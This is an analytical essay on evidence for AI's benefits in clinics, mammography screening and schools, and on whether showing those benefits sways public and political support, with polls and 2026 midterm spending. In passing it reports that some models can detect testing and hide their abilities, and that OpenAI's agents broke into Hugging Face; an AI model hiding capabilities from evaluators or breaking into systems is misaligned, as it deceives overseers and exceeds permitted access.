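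Journals publish cases like these because they are baffling, so we can learn little from the results about ordinary patients. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease, and a tool wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of the others. The tool will raise about 50 false alarms for each real case, and each false alarm could lead to needless tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

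Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had earlier run a test closer to clinical practice. They gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients and graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. It often did better than doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's answers could neither help nor hurt them.

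### What pilots reveal

A Google algorithm matched specialists at spotting diabetic eye disease in stored photographs. Emma Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that when nurses in 11 Thai clinics tried the system, it rejected 21% of their 1,838 images as too poor to judge.

Njeri's employer, Penda Health, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. In February 2024 it introduced the first version of her tool, AI Consult, which gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's staff reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice. But *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

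The second version runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal after each step of the visit. Clinicians must acknowledge a red one before they continue. Penda had considered checking only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also raised red alerts for minor gaps in a patient's history, so Penda made the rule for red alerts more lenient, because clinicians who see too many alerts stop reading them. It chose OpenAI's GPT-4o partly for its speed, and a benchmark would have captured almost none of these considerations.

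### Fewer errors, but no clear change for patients

Penda then gave the new version to about half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who rated the written records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The AI group avoided about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Looking back, Devex reported that the result felt like a turning point to people in global health.

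Most of the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, but a more important limitation is that the raters read notes without seeing the patients. A tool that reminds a clinician to write down an examination improves the record even if the clinician would have done the examination anyway. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

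*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial that measured patient outcomes. The researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

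The clinicians with AI did write better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. There are several likely reasons why this did not clearly help patients.

- Most patients recover anyway. With a failure rate of 2%, there was little left to improve.
- Clinicians often disregarded the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 195. The experts thought that the clinicians' response was unjustified in 716 cases.
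- Penda's care was already good. Years earlier, simple reminders without AI and other quality work had raised its compliance with medical guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards might gain more. But those clinics might also lack the staff or medicines to act on the advice. The tool could be worth having even without a measurable health gain, because the model cost $0.04 per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient. The $0.04 doesn't include the computers and staff needed to support the model.

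The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is more favorable, mentioning studies in Kenya that "demonstrated improved outcomes" from clinical AI support. If this refers to the Penda study, the improvement appeared in the records but not in patients' recovery.

### Reading mammograms

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a much narrower tool. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

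| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (approximate) | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings (approximate) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

(The first two rows are calculated from the published rates.)

In a screening trial, AI helped radiologists find a larger share of cancers without more false alarms, and interim results had shown a 44% lower reading workload. The main question was whether the lighter workload would lead radiologists to miss cancers that then appeared between screenings. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rate of these cancers up to 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower, and the upper end of the uncertainty range was 18% higher. But the drop from 93 cases to 82 was not statistically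 significant, so the trial shows only that AI was no worse on this measure.

The table also suggests a limit to the benefit. Radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been noticed before the next screening. Finding them early may spare some women harsher treatment. Other women may have had tumours that would never have caused them problems, and treating these women harms them. Longer follow-up is needed to learn whether fewer women die.

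### Practice with AI, exams without it

Evidence about schools is thinner. A Stanford review in November 2026 found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect (Schwartz, 2026, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*), up from 20 in the group's previous review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*). Much of the research in the earlier review involved adults or very short experiments, and none of the strong studies tested pupils in American schools. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) adds five that did, but warns against generalising from them to all American schools.

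Some published summaries of the research are far more positive. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reports that a new review found these summaries deeply flawed. Averaging many weak studies gives a number that looks precise but doesn't remove a bias the studies share.

A trial with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Türkiye shows how impressive results with AI can mislead. Students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. The chatbot raised their practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot did worse than those who had practised without it, and the tutor mostly just prevented that harm.

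Schwartz similarly reports that in the newer studies, students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them exercises than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The results for teachers are more encouraging. Fesler and colleagues found that AI cut the time teachers spent planning lessons without making the lessons worse.

### From a trial to lasting use

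Many projects never get beyond a pilot. In Uganda, about 23 of 36 mobile-phone health projects from 2008 and 2009 went no further, according to *Beyond pilotitis* (2017) by Fei Huang, Sean Blaschke and Henry Lucas. Uganda's health ministry was so frustrated that it halted new digital health projects in 2012. Those projects did not use AI, but like AI projects they depended on outside money, local staff and a ministry willing to take over. Few of the AI devices on the American market produce many insurance claims either.

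A tool can also spread without good evidence. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues found that at one hospital system it had missed 67% of sepsis patients while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Other harms take time to develop. In an observational study in Poland, doctors who had become used to AI during colonoscopies found growths in 22% of examinations without it, down from 28% before the AI was introduced, though something else may have contributed to the drop.

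The UN panel's main finding on benefits is that access alone achieves little. Tools work where there are also good data, trained people, institutions that can act on the results and work routines that fit the technology. The panel's best example is from India, where AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The programme saved thousands from blindness because an existing care network made sure patients got treatment.

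A made-up example shows how much that network matters. Suppose 50 people in a district are going blind, an AI tool finds 45 of them, and a third of those 45 get treatment, which saves the sight of 15 people. A perfect tool would raise that to about 17, while doubling the share who get treatment would raise it to 30. But a company can more easily demonstrate a better tool at an exhibition stand than a service that helps people get treated, such as a bus to the eye hospital.

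"The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist," said Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, in a statement the United Nations released with the report. This weakens the argument that poor districts should get AI quickly because their alternatives are worse. Those districts may have the most to gain, but a tool is also most likely to fail there.

In the panel's farming example, households in 12 countries ate better when early warnings of drought or crop failure triggered help such as cash payments. To find out how much of this was due to AI, researchers would have to compare these results with those from the same help triggered by older forecasts.

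### One trial for safety and benefit

In medicine and teaching, a trial that measures benefit usually measures harm too. A screening tool that misses cancers is both less useful and more dangerous, and one that raises false alarms wastes money and frightens healthy women. The exam in Türkiye could have shown either a gain or a loss in learning, and it showed a loss. For a single application, then, testing for safety and testing for usefulness are largely the same work.

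AI models can change before a trial's results are published. Penda's trial enrolled patients for only 12 weeks, but the Swedish trial's results came out more than three years after the last woman joined. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time, because newer models are likely to reason better. A new version can also introduce new errors, so a good result for one version is weaker evidence about the next.

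Detecting rare harms takes far more patients than testing usefulness. If AI Consult's advice killed one patient in 10,000, there would be a 63% chance of no such death among the 4,693 patients analysed in the trial's AI group. Yet Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day, so it would lose about 37 patients a year. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial could not rule out rare harms, and that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions might take more than 100,000 patients. Detecting such harms therefore requires monitoring after release.

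Tests of a model's benefits measure almost nothing about its potential for misuse. The trial in Kenya measured what happened to Penda's patients, but it could not measure what a stranger might do with GPT-4o, the general-purpose model behind the tool. A model could pass trials in hospitals and schools and still help someone attack a power grid. Success in a trial may even indicate greater risk where the same skill can heal or harm, as in virus design.

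Nobody can run a controlled trial of a biological attack, so evaluators ask models for dangerous help under artificial conditions. The United Nations panel says such tests can mislead, partly because companies design most of the tests of their own models and choose which data to share. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and might not show their full abilities. Hospital trials are less vulnerable to these problems because researchers count how many patients recover rather than judging the model's answers.

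This is one reason to prefer a narrow tool where it works as well as a general one. The Swedish system reads mammograms and can't write malicious software, so a trial in a screening programme covers most of what could go wrong. The panel also considers task-specific AI easier to govern in high-stakes fields. But a clinic like Njeri's uses a general-purpose model because it sees patients with every kind of complaint, and no clinic can on its own test such a model for misuse.

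## Do demonstrations of benefit win public and political support?

Support for AI, support for a particular company or project, and support for safety rules are separate attitudes, so demonstrating AI's benefits could raise one and leave the others unchanged. A woman whose tumour an AI system helped to find may be grateful for it and still vote against a data centre near her home, and she may also want stricter rules for frontier models. Demonstrating benefits could even weaken support for safety rules, if people who become more hopeful about AI see less need to restrain it.

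Most of the evidence comes from the United States in 2025 and 2026. The experiments usually record people's views minutes after showing them a message, while the political campaigns ran for weeks or months.

### Opinions just after a hopeful message

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative description of AI's environmental effects, chosen at random. The positive description made people more optimistic about those effects and more willing to subsidise the adoption of AI-based technology, but less supportive of regulation. Demonstrating AI's climate benefits could therefore win support for AI while reducing support for safety rules, though some participants may have taken "regulation" to mean rules on energy use.

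*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, reports an earlier American experiment in which people who read a description of AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one of AI as a Pandora's box. That comparison can't show whether the hopeful description raised support or the fearful one lowered it. Pictures of virtual assistants, household robots or menacing film robots made no difference by themselves, which is a reason to doubt that dancing robots at an exhibition change many people's views.

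Effects outside an experiment are usually smaller, because people skip advertisements, forget them and hear the other side. In 59 experiments that Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported in 2020, political advertisements changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point on average. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with a similarly small effect. So if a campaign about AI's benefits barely changes opinion, that is normal and doesn't prove that people are unusually resistant to good news about AI.

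In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the related fear that talk of human extinction makes people forget present problems such as bias. In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Participants were already more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Reading about catastrophic risks made them worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms.

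So ordinary readers can worry about two dangers at once, though the two may still compete for time on a summit's agenda. The result doesn't show whether news of benefits distracts people from risks, but Brodeur and colleagues' finding on regulation suggests that it sometimes does.

### Testing the scripts

Campaigners on both sides also test messages before they pay to broadcast them. These tests are less reliable than academic experiments because the sponsor usually wants a particular message to win.

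The Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and two partners tested warnings on 1,063 people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and that existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

In August 2026 the research firm Engagious (2026) tested two scripts on focus groups, one in favour of regulation and one "techno-optimistic". Participants did not believe many of the optimistic script's claims about benefits. At first they also dismissed the other script's warnings about future dangers as fearmongering. The researchers then replaced references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the warnings became much more persuasive. Most participants had not heard of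 the break-in, which may help explain why it had so little visible effect on the use of AI that summer. But focus groups are small, and the researchers wanted a script that would persuade people to support regulation, so they had less reason to improve the optimistic one.

Persuasive scripts can also be false. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works for Democrats, tested a political advertisement claiming that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of American jobs within five years. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objected that this number had no credible basis. ITIF, a think tank, generally favours light regulation, but it is right that testing a false claim reveals little about how voters would respond to an accurate one.

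In the same Blue Rose survey of 6,594 Americans, 44% were optimistic about AI and 41% were pessimistic, but 57% thought it was advancing too fast and only 2% too slowly. Many of the optimists must therefore have been content with the current pace or wanted a slower one.

### Would people give up speed for safety?

In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed, as Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, so the result is unlikely to reflect a sponsor's preference for caution.

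Later polls with different wording gave similar results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025 eight in ten voters favoured careful development, while two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter regulation even when warned that America might lose its lead. In May 2026, voters again ranked protecting the public interest above promoting innovation, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

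A forced choice like this assumes the trade-off it is supposed to measure. Someone who believes safer AI will spread faster has no way to say so and will probably choose the rules. The answers also don't show how much delay people would accept. Someone who would wait a month for a better-tested cancer tool, but not five years, gives the same answer as someone who would wait forever.

Answers to Gallup's other questions suggest that most people want both. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If 80% hold one view and 79% the other, at least 59% must hold both (80 + 79 − 100).

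Support for safety rules remains high when polls don't ask people to make a trade-off. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in spring 2026 that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% of Americans thought it had done too much. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% would require companies to publish the results of safety tests, and 80% would let the federal government block a system that posed a risk.

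These questions have the opposite weakness, because they present rules as having no drawbacks. Some of the 89% might change their minds if publishing the results delayed a medicine they needed. A better survey would name specific uses of AI and randomly vary how long the rules would delay them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to this with an experiment in which people in seven countries compared policies with randomly varied features. They generally preferred safety to innovation.

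### What the industry advertised

In 2023, TechNet, an association of technology executives, announced AI for America, a $25 million campaign about AI's benefits. Its first advertisement showed how AI was helping to solve major problems. TechNet said the advertisement ran on television and online in Washington, DC, so officials were probably an important part of the audience.

Much of the later money promoted a national AI policy that would override state laws. Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors, started in October 2025 as an offshoot of Leading the Future, the industry's largest campaign network (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). A month later, it began a $10 million campaign for such a policy (Newsio, 2025).

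Build American AI also advertised for supporters, asking people to help the American AI industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* estimates that the group spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements that helped it gather at least 500,000 names, or roughly a dollar a name. Filling in a form after seeing an advertisement shows some interest, but it doesn't mean the advertisement changed anyone's opinion.

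The campaign to override state laws had little visible success with the public. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. The results, published in *The AI Safety Majority*, showed that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, half would let states act until Congress did, and another 20% would let states keep their own rules indefinitely. Illinois passed its audit law the following month.

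Tanner and colleagues report that some participants at a Brookings forum on 23 July 2026 saw little sustained work to make the case that AI will improve people's lives. The industry had the money for such work, but its advertisements about China or federal law don't show anyone a useful application. In February, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, launched an $8 million advertising campaign for AI regulation (Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*).

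In August Build American AI turned to defending local data centre projects. It had about $50 million and planned to spend millions on the effort, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It argued for construction that would benefit communities first, and praised the approach in Texas, where the governor wanted companies to pay their own infrastructure costs.

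In November, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The advertisements had run for only about two months, and nobody has compared towns that saw them with similar towns that didn't. Opponents are also more likely to get a measure on the ballot where they are already strong, so the 41 places don't represent the country. Still, this is the clearest evidence on support for particular projects, because people voted on the projects themselves.

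### Candidates, money and a Democratic wave

The November 2026 midterms also tested the industry's political spending. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The $250 million reported in headlines combines AI and cryptocurrency spending, and cryptocurrency accounted for $170 million of it, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The AI groups spent about $79 million across 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $72.3 million, of which groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million and groups that wanted lighter ones spent $27.9 million. Leading the Future therefore did not simply lose after its side outspent the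 other, although it finished with more than $20 million unspent.

| Groups | Main backers | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | Lost three competitive races with Republicans; won safe seats and one Florida seat with a Democrat |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million | Four Democrats won; one Republican won and four lost |
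| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Democratic donors, technology workers and teachers' unions | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Gage names 13 candidates outside the safe seats whom Leading the Future or Public First backed. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been correct for 12 of them. Predicting that every Public First candidate would win and every Leading the Future candidate would lose would have been correct for eight. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

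The perfect record in the last row of the table is also less impressive than it looks. Gage's count of 11 out of 11 covers only ten people, because both groups targeted Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the swing to Democrats.

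A Democratic primary in New York in June avoided this problem, since everyone belonged to the same party. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, according to Fortune (2026). Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so his victory is weak evidence that voters wanted light regulation.

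None of these races tested whether demonstrations of benefit persuade voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Money from Leading the Future paid for one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Groups funded by Public First likewise praised or criticised Trump to suit the audience. Both sides apparently thought that other subjects would win more votes than AI.

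### Did AI move votes?

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, calls AI a "newly prominent issue". Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win key races. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) interprets the result as support for AI guardrails. She is a Democratic member of Congress and a co-author of an AI bill, so she has an interest in that interpretation.

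Hashim (2026) is more sceptical. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a piece for the AI newsletter Transformer, he concludes that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

Gage reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hashim, because a voter can sincerely call an issue a major factor and still choose the party she always chooses. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't distinguish people worried about electricity bills from people worried about losing control of frontier models. Hashim's reading is safer until somebody compares similar voters who heard different amounts about AI.

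The effect may be larger on politicians than on voters. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less. He thinks a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models could pass in early 2027, though it would still need the president's signature. WilmerHale advises companies to be careful about making voluntary commitments, because Congress and state officials may compare what companies promise with what they do. Some companies might respond by promising less, which would make binding rules more important.

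### Three explanations for weak persuasion

J.B. Branch, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, blames distrust of technology companies. Branch (2026), in *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz*, argues that no fellowship or training academy can repair the trust they have lost over two decades. Some evidence supports this. In a survey of 1,099 Americans, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. Verasight also found widespread doubt about rules that the industry drafts for itself.

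But distrust can weaken a message only if people know who sent it. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, and many viewers of the election advertisements couldn't have guessed that AI money paid for them. Critics tried to tell them. Annie Andrews, who won the Senate race in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and Guardrails Alliance said it wanted to make AI money "politically toxic". An experiment could measure the effect of distrust by showing people the same film about a medical tool, attributed at random to an AI company, a hospital or nobody.

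Another explanation is that the benefits feel remote compared with worries about jobs and electricity. A majority of Americans already agree that AI will unlock new possibilities and relieve suffering, although three quarters think it incapable of ethical decisions (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*). Demonstrations of future cures therefore repeat what many people already accept, and they don't address the concerns of a factory worker who expects to lose her job or a family whose electricity bill has gone up.

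In Annenberg's survey, only 14% expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs. CBS News (2026) found in May that most Americans of all ages expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. This explanation fits the evidence best, since it also accounts for the votes against data centres and for why warnings about jobs were effective in message tests. It implies that a company could gain more local support by paying for a town's grid connection than by advertising a vaccine. But that support would be for a project, and would not give people a reason to think frontier models are safe.

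People's own experience of AI could matter more than either advertisements or distrust. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 46% of AI users trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 31% of all adults, though this may be because people who trust AI are more likely to use it. But opinion has not improved as use has spread, which suggests that experience alone doesn't win people over. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults in June, found that use had grown and that 68% considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. Trust had hardly changed, and people had become less optimistic about AI's effects on the economy, productivity and jobs.

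People's good experiences with AI may not carry over to their opinions about its effects on society. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% of Americans considered AI very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. Someone who gets good help from a chatbot every day learns that it is useful without learning how many jobs it will replace or who else is using it.

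### Where AI is more popular

Opinion of AI is much more favourable in parts of Asia. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Part of the gap arises because online samples in poorer countries include too many educated people from cities, but the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

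Exhibitions such as Delhi's can't explain the difference in trust, because people in India were already among the most trusting in the 2022 survey by Gillespie's research programme, more than three years before the Delhi summit. Governments in Asia may have made a better case for AI, but economic growth may matter more, since people who have seen new technology arrive together with higher incomes have a reason to expect the same from AI.

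People in most of these countries still care about safety despite AI's popularity. In 2022 a majority in all of the programme's 17 countries except India considered AI regulation necessary, including in China and Brazil, where trust in AI was high.
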